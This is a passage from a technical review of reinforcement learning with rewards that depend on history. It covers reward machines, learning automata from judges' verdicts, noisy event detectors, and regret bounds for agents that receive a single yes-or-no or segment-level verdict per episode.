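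Theory gives another reason to tell the learner about the machine. Regret is the total reward that an agent loses, compared with an optimal policy, while it learns. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) considers machines in which the same event can lead to different machine states with fixed probabilities, as when a coffee machine sometimes dispenses nothing. Its regret bound over T steps has a leading term proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

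$$\sqrt{HOAT},$$

where H is the episode length, O the number of environment observations and A the number of actions. The number of machine states does not appear. If the learner instead treated each pair of observation and machine state as unrelated to the others, O would be ten times larger for a ten-state machine, and this term would grow by a factor of about 3.2. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) covers tasks without separate episodes. Its bound has one term for the environment and another for the machine's random transitions, and only the second contains the number of machine states explicitly. Both terms also grow with the time it can take to travel between states of the product, which a complicated machine may lengthen.

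### Counters and stacks

A finite machine can't count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example of what no reward machine can track in general. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a reward for taking equal numbers of steps to the left and right. But if episodes have H steps, the difference between the two numbers has at most 2H + 1 values, and a large enough machine can store it. The obstacle is then the amount of memory required. Verdicts about whether a total reaches a threshold also require this memory, since the state must include a running total.

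In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to reward machines, a list in which the machine can read and remove only the latest entry. In their example, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route in reverse. The machine puts each outward move on the stack and removes one entry for each correct move back. A table with a row for every possible stack of up to ten moves in four directions would have 1,398,101 rows. But the agent needs only the latest entry to choose its next move on the way back, which leaves five cases: four directions and an empty stack.

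Varricchione and colleagues compare their stack-based machines with counting reward automata, which Bester and colleagues proposed in 2024. With two or more counters, these automata can express any rule that a computer program can check, but the agent's policy must account for every combination of counter values. For some rules that a stack handles easily, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The stack-based machines have less of an advantage in tasks where even the best policy needs information from deep in the stack.

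### When the detectors make mistakes

The discussion so far assumes that the labelling function is always right. In practice, a camera, a classifier or a language model may have to decide whether an event has occurred, and any error carries over into the machine's later states. A detector with an independent 2% chance of error at each step will make at least one mistake in about 64% of 50-step episodes.

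*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why replacing yes-or-no detections with probabilities isn't enough. A robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose it thinks a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats each dig there as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. But the chance is still 30%, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. In the experiments, agents that updated their beliefs this way kept digging in the same place.

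In another task, a cleaning agent stayed in the foyer while its belief that the kitchen was clean kept rising. In a driving task, agents that instead accepted the detector's best guess often reversed through a junction, where their forward-facing camera couldn't see the red light.

Li and colleagues had more success with a model that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, and can therefore learn that repeated detections are related. Over eight runs per task, its agents performed about as well as agents with perfect detectors. But the model needs training data labelled with the true machine states and must be retrained for each new machine. The agents also received the true rewards during training, so detector errors affected only their memory. If the same detectors determine the reward, their errors can change what the agent learns to do.

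### Machines written by language models

*ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to turn a task description into a reward machine. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, combine this idea with noisy detection. A language model writes the machine from a description, and a vision-language model identifies the events visible in each image. In ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's version. The other six were malformed, so a routine check could probably catch them.

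The method keeps a probability for each machine state instead of picking one state. It combines the vision model's known error rates with facts about the environment, such as that a locked drawer can't be open. The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward that the machine has output so far. These changes telescope, so the episode's total reward equals the machine's expected total at the end, given the detections.

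The next table gives success rates on four robot tasks, averaged over five runs. In the first column of results, the vision model judged only whether the agent had completed the whole task, and the agent had no reward machine.

| Task | Whole-task judgement | Machine, detections taken as true | Machine, probabilities over states | Machine, true events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
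| Close and lock both | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The machines usually helped a lot. But in the first task, a machine that accepted every detection did worse on average than a judgement of the whole task, which suggests that dividing a verdict into events can make results worse if the detectors are poor. Closing and locking was the only task that required the vision model to recognise a closed drawer and window, which it did badly. True event labels raised the success rate from 0.53 to 0.97.

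Parac and Ardon used expert-written machines for these training runs and evaluated the language model's machines separately. They also needed some correctly labelled episodes to estimate the detector's error rates. The results therefore don't show how well the whole process works from a description alone. The descriptions also named specific events, such as picking up a red box, then a green one, then a blue one. An editor who asks for a convincing report hasn't named any events for a machine to track.

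If nobody can state the rule, the agent has to infer the reward machine from judged episodes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this even with noisy detectors, and its agents perform about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. But the designer must still decide in advance which events to detect.

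## Can the judge's rule be learned from labelled episodes?

When a judge can't write the rule down, an algorithm can try to infer the missing memory from verdicts on finished episodes, either as an explicit automaton or as the hidden state of a neural network. Both approaches have worked in small simulated tasks. With either approach, though, several rules often fit the judge's verdicts but give different verdicts on episodes the judge has not seen.

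### Learning an automaton by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin published $L^*$, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton by making two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm asks for the verdict on one sequence of events. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, and a teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, which is a sequence the automaton misclassifies.

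As Gaon and Brafman describe it, $L^*$ keeps a list of beginnings and a list of test endings. It treats two beginnings as the same automaton state if their verdicts agree after every ending on the list. Suppose an editor accepts reports of any length as long as all parts use the same units. The editor accepts the empty report and both one-part reports, so the first automaton $L^*$ proposes accepts everything.

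The teacher might answer with a metric part followed by an imperial one, which the editor rejects. "Add an imperial part" is then a useful test, because the editor rejects the result after a metric part but accepts it after an empty report. The second automaton still wrongly accepts an imperial part followed by a metric one, so "add a metric part" becomes a test too. The third automaton is correct. Its four states correspond to the four distinct rows of verdicts below, where 1 means accepted.

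| Beginning | Add nothing | Add an imperial part | Add a metric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty report | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Metric | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Imperial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Metric, imperial | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm must also check which state follows each further part. In total it needs verdicts on 19 different reports, none longer than four parts.

In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020) turn both kinds of query into experiments. The agent has a model of how the environment responds to its actions, but not of how the rewards depend on the past. It learns that dependence as a Mealy machine, an automaton that outputs a reward for each event. In one task, the agent finds a treasure map, buys equipment or hires a guide, collects the treasure and sells it to a jeweller.

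To answer a membership query about one such sequence, a planner computes how the agent can best produce it. The agent starts again whenever the wrong event occurs. If each attempt succeeds with probability α, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$, which approaches 1 as n grows.

No teacher is available to answer equivalence queries, so the agent acts on its current machine until it receives a reward that the machine did not predict. An expert also supplies a value that a good policy should reach. If the best policy under the current machine falls short of this value, the machine must be wrong, and the agent acts randomly until it finds a counterexample. Rens and colleagues prove that, if the expert's value is achievable, the agent eventually learns a machine whose best policy has a predicted value at least that high. When the agent follows that policy, it either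 earns the predicted average reward or finds an error in the machine. The machine may still be wrong about episodes that this policy never produces.

In three small grid worlds, the method learned the correct machines, using between 835 and 6,060 membership queries on average. For an office delivery task, it found a machine with two fewer states than the one the experimenters had written, because theirs had two pairs of equivalent states.

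### Learning from a fixed set of examples

If nobody can run new experiments, the learner has only the episodes already judged. Two classical results suggest that learning the rule from these alone is much harder. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn automata in general from random examples. These are limits on computation, separate from limits on how much information the verdicts carry.

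If the learner can query a teacher, the number of queries grows only polynomially. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) gives a bound proportional to $k^2 + kmn^2$ for k types of event, n automaton states and counterexamples of length at most m. Queries help because the learner can ask about the episodes that separate two states, which a fixed data set may not contain.

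Practical algorithms for fixed data rely on heuristics. Gaon and Brafman use one called evidence-driven state merging (EDSM). It starts with a tree that has a node for every beginning of a sequence in the data, then merges nodes as long as no accepted sequence ends at the same node as a rejected one. Some merges force others. For example, if the empty report and a report with one metric part share a node, reports with any number of metric parts must share it too. Merging lets the automaton classify new sequences, but one wrong early merge can spoil the result, so the algorithm starts with the merges supported by the most labelled evidence.

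Gaon and Brafman compared $L^*$ and EDSM in two environments. In the simpler one, an agent chose among several levers and earned a reward for a certain sequence, such as lever 1 four times and then lever 3. $L^*$ did much better here because the agent could produce any sequence the algorithm queried.

In the other environment, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid earned a bonus for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. Each move succeeded 60% of the time, so a query that required ten successful moves would succeed on about 0.6% of attempts. After a set number of failures, the program recorded the sequence as unrewarded. $L^*$ made little progress on this task, while EDSM came close to the best policy when paired with one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested. But when the bonus required two moves to the right just before picking fruit, $L^*$ found the best policy and EDSM did not.

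The agent that Rens and colleagues trained had easier queries to answer, because its machine read only a few significant events and a wasted move between them did no harm.

### What a final verdict leaves out

That agent also saw a reward after every event. Finding the map, hiring a guide, collecting the treasure and selling it earned 10, 70, 95 and 180, so the learner could use a single run to answer queries about its shorter beginnings too. A judge who gives a verdict only at the end labels just the complete episode. When an editor rejects a 20-part report, the learner doesn't find out which part broke the rule.

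$L^*$ can still work if the judge will assess an unfinished episode as if it were complete. If a valid report must have exactly ten parts, the learner can treat all shorter reports as rejected. The automaton then has to count parts as well as track units, which takes 21 states instead of four unless the state already includes the step number.

Parac and colleagues study an intermediate case. Their agent earns 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the episode stops as soon as either happens. The end of the episode therefore shows when the outcome was decided, which an editor's verdict on a finished report would not. The number of queries also matters more with a human judge, because a person would have to give thousands of verdicts, whereas the environment answered those 6,060 queries in the office task.

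### A memory learned by a neural network

Early and colleagues don't need a list of events chosen in advance, because their model learns a summary of the past directly from states and actions. They write the verdict, a numerical score, as

$$V(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),$$

where h is the hidden state and δ updates it after each step. A recurrent network learns both R and δ by reducing the squared error in its predicted totals. Like CoDeTr, the model lets a step's reward depend on earlier steps, but it carries the past forward in a compact summary, here just two numbers.

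In the first four of the five tasks used to test the method, the agent moved around a square for 100 steps, and the state contained only its position.

| Task | How the agent earns reward |
|---|---|
| Timer | Each step in the treasure zone costs 1 during the first 50 steps and earns 1 afterwards |
| Moving | The treasure zone moves from side to side |
| Key | The treasure zone pays only after the agent has visited a key zone |
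| Charger | The treasure zone pays more, up to a limit, the longer the agent has spent charging |
| Lunar Lander | A spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover |

In Timer and Moving, the reward depends only on the agent's position and the step number, so these verdicts are additive. The other three depend on what the agent did earlier.

A baseline limited to Markov rewards was very poor at predicting the totals. These are the mean squared errors for the Key task, averaged over ten runs:

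| Model | Error in episode total | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Markov baseline | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Recurrent, differences between predicted partial totals | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Recurrent, step rewards predicted directly | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Same, with the current state and action as an extra input | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The baseline's typical error in the total was about 2.8 points, compared with 0.6 for the last model. The model that used differences, as RUDDER does, predicted totals best, but its errors in the step rewards were on average almost as large as the baseline's and varied widely between runs. Accurate totals therefore don't guarantee that a model has found the right step rewards.

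Early and colleagues then trained agents using both the learned rewards and the learned hidden state. Agents trained with the last model in the table performed closest to those given the true rewards and true hidden state, and beat them on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly, which confirms that the policy needs the hidden state too. In Lunar Lander, agents learned to land with all three recurrent models, but they reliably learned to take off again and hover only with the last model.

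The models also tolerated many wrong labels. In the four navigation tasks, Early and colleagues had to swap at least 30% of the labels between episodes before their best model did as badly as the baseline did with correct labels. The one exception was the error in Timer's step rewards.

All the labels came from synthetic oracles, programs that computed the exact score. Early and colleagues acknowledge that people would label fewer episodes than the oracles did, and would find comparisons or ratings such as "good" and "bad" easier to give than exact scores. An exact score also contains much more information than a yes or no. The experiments show that a network can recover a hidden rule from plentiful numerical scores, but they don't show whether it could recover one from an editor's verdicts.

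### Different rules that fit the same verdicts

Suppose a learner has only the editor's verdicts on the four possible two-part reports. The only two-state automata that fit these verdicts are one that accepts any report with an even number of imperial parts and one that accepts any report with an even number of metric parts. The editor's actual rule for reports of any length needs four states, so a learner that picks the smallest automaton that fits will pick one of the two wrong ones. These two automata give opposite results on every three-part report, because one of the two counts must be even and the other odd.

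*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this preference for small machines but corrects the result with new data. Its algorithm keeps a smallest machine that fits everything observed so far and replaces it when a counterexample appears. The true machine always fits, so the learned one never grows larger than the true one, and the revisions eventually stop. For the editor's rule, two more verdicts would eliminate both false automata, because the editor accepts both an all-metric and an all-imperial report of three parts, and each false automaton rejects one of them. When several rules fit the verdicts so far, the most useful episode to show the judge is therefore one on which the rules disagree.

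Some differences between rules can't be learned from any amount of data. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer reward machines from an agent's optimal behaviour instead of from verdicts. They prove that enough of this behaviour identifies the machine up to an equivalence class, whose members all lead to the same behaviour in that environment. In one example, a robot must stack blocks in two arrangements in sequence without passing through a forbidden one. Once it succeeds or fails, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts randomly in both cases. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fit this behaviour, as does a smaller machine with three. Verdicts would help here by separating the successes from the failures.

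Rens and Raskin point out, however, that if a sequence of events is impossible in the environment, verdicts can't determine its reward, so the learner can fill in any value. This is harmless until someone uses the machine in a different environment where the sequence can occur.

Good performance doesn't prove that the learner has found the rule. In one of Gaon and Brafman's tests, an agent with automata learned by EDSM did better than an agent with the correct automaton. The learned automata had partly encoded where the objects were on that map. The network that Early and colleagues trained on the Key task separated agents with the key from agents without it, but its hidden state also varied with the agents' horizontal position, which the rule doesn't use.

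### Noisy events and human judges

When an event is rare, even an accurate detector's reports of it can often be wrong. Parac and colleagues give an example in which 2 of 108 grid cells contain coffee and a sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is only 65%.

If a learner treats every detection as true, there may be no reward machine that fits the episodes, as in a worked example in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022). If a detector sometimes mistakes imperial units for metric, two reports can produce the same detections but receive different verdicts. Parac and colleagues instead sample many possible event sequences for each episode. Their algorithm then looks for a machine that minimizes the sum of its rule length and the penalties for samples it gets wrong. The algorithm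 can therefore ignore unlikely sequences, but it could also discard rare ones that are real, so it adds examples generated from its current machine. Agents trained this way outperformed agents that had a recurrent memory but no machine.

The method assumes that the final outcome is always correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* allows bounded noise in the reward. If two rewards differ by more than the noise could explain, they can't come from the same transition, and the learner has to change the machine's structure. This test suits numerical scores, but a mistaken "no" looks the same as a correct one, so for yes-or-no verdicts the learner would need repeated judgements or a model of how often the judge errs.

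Much of the research on learning from comparisons also uses simulated judges. The simulated judge in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories instead of short clips because Knox and colleagues found a mismatch between summed rewards and human choices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses synthetic labels in its main experiments and crowdsourced ones in an additional test. It suggests that crowdsourced labels may mix several patterns of preference, which its algorithms would struggle to capture. For example, no single rule fits both an editor who accepts either system of units and one who insists on metric.

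*PrefMoE* (2026) uses crowdsourced labels to compare several reward models, including a Markov model and a transformer that reads whole segments of a trajectory. It evaluates the resulting agents by standard task scores and success rates, which measure whether the labels produced a capable robot. A reward model could do well on these measures without recovering the rule the labellers followed.

The rule people judge by can also change with the instructions they are given. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports experiments in which people trained to judge by summed reward or by regret followed that model more closely than a control group did. Reward functions learned from the regret group's labels also produced near-optimal behaviour more often. A developer can therefore make a rule easier to learn by teaching it to the judges, but the learned rule may then reflect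 the training more than the judges' original standards.

Another option is to ask judges for reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose between two clips and label the reasons for their choice, and the model learns to predict both. A reason such as "the units changed halfway" would eliminate many candidate rules. This model still scores a clip by aggregating predicted rewards for its steps, so it would also need a memory of earlier steps to use such a reason fully.

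## Can an agent learn from one yes-or-no verdict per episode?

Learning a judge's rule from scratch takes many verdicts, because the learner must discover which facts about an episode matter. The task is easier if a designer can list those facts in advance and only their weights are unknown. Chatterji and colleagues prove that, in this case, an agent can learn from a single noisy yes or no per episode. Their guarantee weakens quickly as the judge's answers become more predictable. The best policy can also be hard to compute, because it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

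### Known features, unknown weights

The agent acts in a process with finitely many states and actions, and it sees its own trajectory τ. A known function φ turns the finished trajectory into d numbers, its features. An unknown vector w gives each feature a weight, and the chance of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}\mid\tau)=\mu\big(w^\top\phi(\tau)\big),$$

where μ is again the logistic function. The weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\tau)$ is the trajectory's score. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most B, so every score lies between −B and B.

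A feature can describe the whole episode. For the two-part report, φ could be 1 if both parts use the same units and −1 if they use different ones. With a weight of 5, the editor would accept 99.3% of consistent reports and 0.7% of mixed ones. But the designer has to think of this feature, since the algorithm learns only the weights.

The least-squares method that Efroni and colleagues use for noisy sums of per-step rewards doesn't work here, because the verdict is a nonlinear function of the score and the score itself need not be a sum over steps.

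The agent's aim is to collect as many "yes" verdicts as possible. If $V^\pi$ is the chance that policy π earns a "yes", $V^*$ is the highest chance that any history-dependent policy can reach, and $\pi_t$ is the policy in episode t, the regret over N episodes is

$$\mathcal R(N)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_t}\big).$$

Regret is the expected number of successes the agent loses while it learns. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, N, the average loss per episode approaches zero.

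### What remembering the score is worth

The logistic example in the first section showed that an agent can benefit from remembering its running total. The gain can be large. Suppose luck in the early steps leaves the agent with a score of +2 or −2, with equal probability. At the last step, it can play safe, which adds nothing, or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability.

| Score before the last step | Chance of "yes" if safe | Chance of "yes" with the gamble |
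|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.881 | 0.631 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.369 |

After −2, losing the gamble lowers the probability of success by only 0.112, because the agent would probably have failed anyway, while winning raises it by 0.612. After +2, losing lowers it by 0.612 and winning raises it by only 0.112. An agent that remembers its score therefore plays safe after +2 and gambles after −2, which succeeds in (0.881 + 0.369)/2 = 62.5% of episodes.

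A Markov policy whose state omits the score succeeds only 50% of the time, whether it always plays safe, always gambles or chooses at random.

### Why predictable verdicts are a problem

When the score is near 0, a small change in it noticeably changes the chance of a "yes". When the score is 5, the curve is almost flat. Chatterji and colleagues measure this with the constant

$$\kappa=\max_{\tau}\ \sup_{\|w\|\le B}\ \frac{1}{\mu'\big(w^\top\phi(\tau)\big)},$$

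the largest inverse slope that any trajectory and any permitted weights could produce. They bound it by exp(B). Since $1/\mu'(z)=e^{z}+2+e^{-z}$, the exact maximum is slightly higher, at $e^{B}+2+e^{-B}$ if some feature vector has length 1, but the growth is exponential either way.

The inverse slope also determines how many verdicts a learner needs to measure a score. From n verdicts on trajectories with the same score z, it can estimate z with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,\mu'(z)}$.

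| Score | Chance of "yes" | Inverse slope | Verdicts needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 | about 88,000 |

At a score of 5, 600 verdicts contain only about four rejections, and nearly all the information about the score comes from counting them.

κ is a worst case, so it can overstate how hard a problem is. With B = 5, the editor's rule has a κ of about 150, yet an agent could learn from a handful of verdicts that consistent reports do better than mixed ones. The difficult task is ranking two trajectories that are both almost certain to pass, or both almost certain to fail.

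### Learning by optimism

The first algorithm that Chatterji and colleagues propose adapts UCBVI, a standard method for ordinary step rewards. It makes optimistic assumptions about uncertain policies. If a policy turns out to be as good as assumed, the agent loses nothing by trying it; otherwise, the episode provides data that correct the estimate. The algorithm goes through four steps in each episode.

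1. It fits the weights to all past verdicts by logistic regression. A penalty of $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ keeps the weights finite even if every verdict so far has been a "yes".
2. It computes how far its prediction for each trajectory could be wrong. With high probability, the error in the predicted chance of a "yes" is at most

$$\sqrt{\kappa}\,\beta_t\,\sqrt{\phi(\tau)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}\phi(\tau)},\qquad \Sigma_t=\kappa I+\sum_{q<t}\phi(\tau_q)\phi(\tau_q)^\top,$$

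   where $\beta_t$ grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. This width is large for combinations of features that earlier trajectories rarely contained.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and gives each state and action a bonus that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits.
4. It adds the width to the predicted chance of a "yes", caps the result at 1, and adds the transition bonuses. It then looks for the history-dependent policy with the highest expected total under the estimated transitions, and runs that policy.

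With high probability, the optimistic value of the chosen policy is at least the true value of the best one. The loss in an episode is then no larger than the gap between the chosen policy's optimistic and true values, and this gap shrinks as data accumulate. For S states and A actions, the resulting bound is

$$\mathcal R(N)\le\tilde O\Big(\big[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA}+H^2+\sqrt{\kappa d}\,(d^3+B^{3/2})\big]\sqrt N+(H+S)HSA\Big),$$

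where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Because regret grows as √N, four times as many episodes halve the average loss. With ordinary step rewards the best possible growth is also √N, with a smaller factor of $\sqrt{HSA}$.

The constants are far too large for practical use. For the editor's single feature, with B = 5, 1,000 episodes and a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, the formula for $\beta_t$ gives about 69,000 at the start. The optimistic chance of a "yes" stays at its cap of 1 throughout the run for every report, so the verdicts never influence what the agent does. The theorem shows how regret grows in the long run, but a working system would need much smaller bonuses.

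### Making the planning tractable

The fourth step is also hard to compute. The optimistic total isn't a sum of step rewards, so the usual backward calculation doesn't apply, and there are far too many history-dependent policies to check one by one. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient planner under two further assumptions. The features must be sums over the steps, $\phi(\tau)=\sum_h\phi_h(s_h,a_h)$, which rules out the "same units" feature. The process must also be explorable, meaning that features from different steps are orthogonal and that, for every direction in feature space, some policy achieves an average of at least ω > 0 in that direction.

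Under the first assumption, a running total is all the planner needs to remember to predict the verdict. The width in step 2 still isn't a sum, so the algorithm replaces it with a larger width that is a sum. The planner then tracks three running totals: the score, the uncertainty about features and the uncertainty about transitions. It rounds each total to a grid and works backwards from the last step, storing the best action for every combination of state and rounded totals.

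The time and memory this takes grow only polynomially, which is what "efficient" means in this theory, but the polynomial is large. If episodes have ten steps, each total lies between −5 and 5, and the plan should come within 0.1 of the best value, the proof uses a grid spacing of 1/6,000. That gives 60,000 values per total and about $2\times10^{14}$ table entries for each state at each step, so an implementation would have to use a much coarser grid. If the weights and transitions were already known, the score alone would be enough, and in the gamble the score takes only two values.

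The second assumption lets the agent collect data in every direction. Before the main run, it repeatedly finds the direction that its data cover least, trains a policy to produce features in that direction, and adds the policy to a mixture. In episode t of the main run, it plays a policy from this mixture with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which gives about $1.5N^{2/3}$ exploratory episodes over N episodes. Regret then grows as $N^{2/3}$ instead of √N. Over a million episodes, $N^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and √N is 1,000. Halving the average regret per episode takes eight times as many episodes.

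In the paper's appendix, Chatterji and colleagues tested REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, rather than either algorithm. An agent moves for 30 steps on a 10 × 15 grid, with a random starting point and a random goal, and gets a 1 if it spends the last three steps at the goal or on marked neighbouring points. They trained a small neural network on this task, using 30 trajectories per update, and over 40 runs the agents learned to reach the goal. The network saw only the current position and the goal, which is enough because the agent can walk to the goal and stay close to it. The result confirms that a policy gradient can learn from one bit per episode, but the task doesn't require memory and its verdicts contain no logistic noise.

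### Is the verdict the goal, or evidence about something else?

Chatterji and colleagues count successes, so the agent's goal is to get a "yes", just as a learner driver's goal might be to pass the driving test. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, use the same logistic curve with a different aim. In their model, every step has a hidden reward, the chance of a "yes" depends on the sum of these rewards, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum. The verdict is only evidence about the hidden rewards. For example, a passenger's thumbs-up might be a rough sign of comfort, and more comfort is always better.

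The two aims can lead to different behaviour. In the gamble above, every policy has an expected score of 0, so an agent that maximises the hidden sum has no reason to prefer any of them. If the gamble instead adds 3 or subtracts 2.8, it adds 0.1 on average, so this agent should always take it and would get a "yes" in 51% of episodes. An agent that aims for the verdict and remembers its score would still get a "yes" in 62.5%.

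Planning is much easier when the goal is to maximize the hidden sum, because a Markov policy is enough and a standard planner can find it. Du and colleagues use Thompson sampling. Their algorithm fits the rewards to past verdicts, adds random noise in proportion to its uncertainty, and plays the best policy for the resulting rewards. It achieves √N regret with efficient planning. This regret isn't comparable with the bounds of Chatterji and colleagues, because it measures lost hidden reward instead of lost successes.

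The choice of aim also changes what flatness costs. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the curve has slope s near the best policy. After N episodes, the agent can't reliably detect a difference in score much smaller than $1/\sqrt{sN}$, so it may keep choosing an option that is worse by that amount. Over N episodes this costs about $\sqrt{N/s}$ in hidden reward. In successes, each mistake costs only s times as much, for a total of about $\sqrt{sN}$. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants:

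| Chance of "yes" near the best policy | Slope | Loss in hidden reward | Loss in successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 200 | 50 |
| 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 1,230 | about 8 |

Flatness hurts an agent trying to maximize the hidden reward but can help one trying to get a yes verdict, because options that are hard to tell apart also succeed almost equally often.

Research on logistic bandits supports the second half of this argument. These are one-step problems in which the agent picks an option and gets a yes or no. Earlier upper bounds on regret grew as κ√N. *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) removed κ from the leading term and left it only in a second-order one. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) then proved that long-run regret grows as $d\sqrt{N/\kappa_*}$, where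 $\kappa_*$ is the inverse slope at the best option, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

Abeille and colleagues also describe a less favourable early phase. Options far down the left tail of the curve almost always get a "no", so trying them loses a lot of reward and reveals little. This phase is short for many sets of options, but it can last long if most options are like this, as they might be for a beginner at a hard task. Chatterji and colleagues' bound for whole episodes still multiplies √N by √κ. The bandit results suggest that this bound is higher than necessary, though they don't cover planning over several steps.

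### Splitting the episode into segments

For an agent that wants the hidden reward, Du and colleagues prove that the damage from flatness is unavoidable. They divide each episode into m equal segments and give the agent a yes or no for each. If step rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, their regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size.

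In the proof, the first action determines whether the agent receives a reward of $r_{\max}$ or slightly less at every step. Both totals are so high that nearly every verdict is a "yes", so the verdicts reveal little about which action is better. The choice would hardly matter if the agent's objective were only to get "yes" verdicts.

More segments help because each one has a smaller total, which keeps the verdicts on the steeper part of the curve. The bounds also contain a factor of √m, which grows with the number of segments. The table shows both factors for the values in Du and colleagues' experiments, H = 100 and $r_{\max}$ = 0.5.

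| Segments | Steps per segment | Exponential factor | Exponential factor × √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 148 | 332 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 15.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.3 | 12.8 |

By this measure, a few segments make an enormous difference, and more than about 20 add little. The figure for one segment shouldn't be read as a forecast, because with 9 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment, the lower bound for a single verdict applies only after more than $10^{21}$ episodes. Before then, the agent may fail to learn the difference between good and excellent. In 30,000 simulated episodes, regret rose steeply as the number of segments dropped from 20 to 1.

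When the judge reports a noisy sum for each segment instead of a yes or no, regret grows only as √(HN), and the number of segments hardly matters. Segment sums give the agent more observations, but it needs the total for the whole episode, and adding the sums together produces as much noise as a single report of the total would have had. Late feedback is therefore a modest problem in this model, and most of the difficulty comes from reducing a large total to one bit.

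Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to large state spaces in which d known features determine rewards and transitions. The exponential factor remains, and the lower bound again nearly matches. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, and find that equal segments give the best guarantee. Their bound includes a sum of inverse slopes, one per segment, which a single long segment can dominate. If an episode's total can reach 10, two equal segments contribute about 300 together, while a split of 8 and 2 contributes almost 3,000, nearly all from the longer segment. The guarantee covers the worst case over possible rewards, and a human judge may still find it easier to rate a drive cut at the junctions.

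Splitting an episode into segments helps only if each segment has a value of its own. If the editor rated each half of the report separately, neither rating could show whether the two halves use the same units.

### Grades and comparisons

A judge could give a grade instead of a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic function with the softmax, its generalisation to several levels, and maximises the average grade. Assuming known transitions and sufficiently varied data, the paper proves a √N regret bound, but the constant is still exponential in B. Combining the bound's terms gives a factor of exp(8B), or about nine million for B = 2, so the proof doesn't show that grades avoid the flatness problem.

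In Elahi and colleagues' main test, an agent had 50 steps to collect three coins on an 8 × 8 grid and reach a goal without ending in a danger zone. Each episode received a grade with four or six levels. The researchers replaced the theoretical width with $10/\sqrt n$ after n episodes. They searched only for Markov policies because planning over histories took too much computation, so their method, like the one in Chatterji and colleagues' experiment, left out the part of the theory that deals with memory. The agents learned good policies within 6,000 episodes, and more slowly when the researchers replaced some of the grades with random ones.

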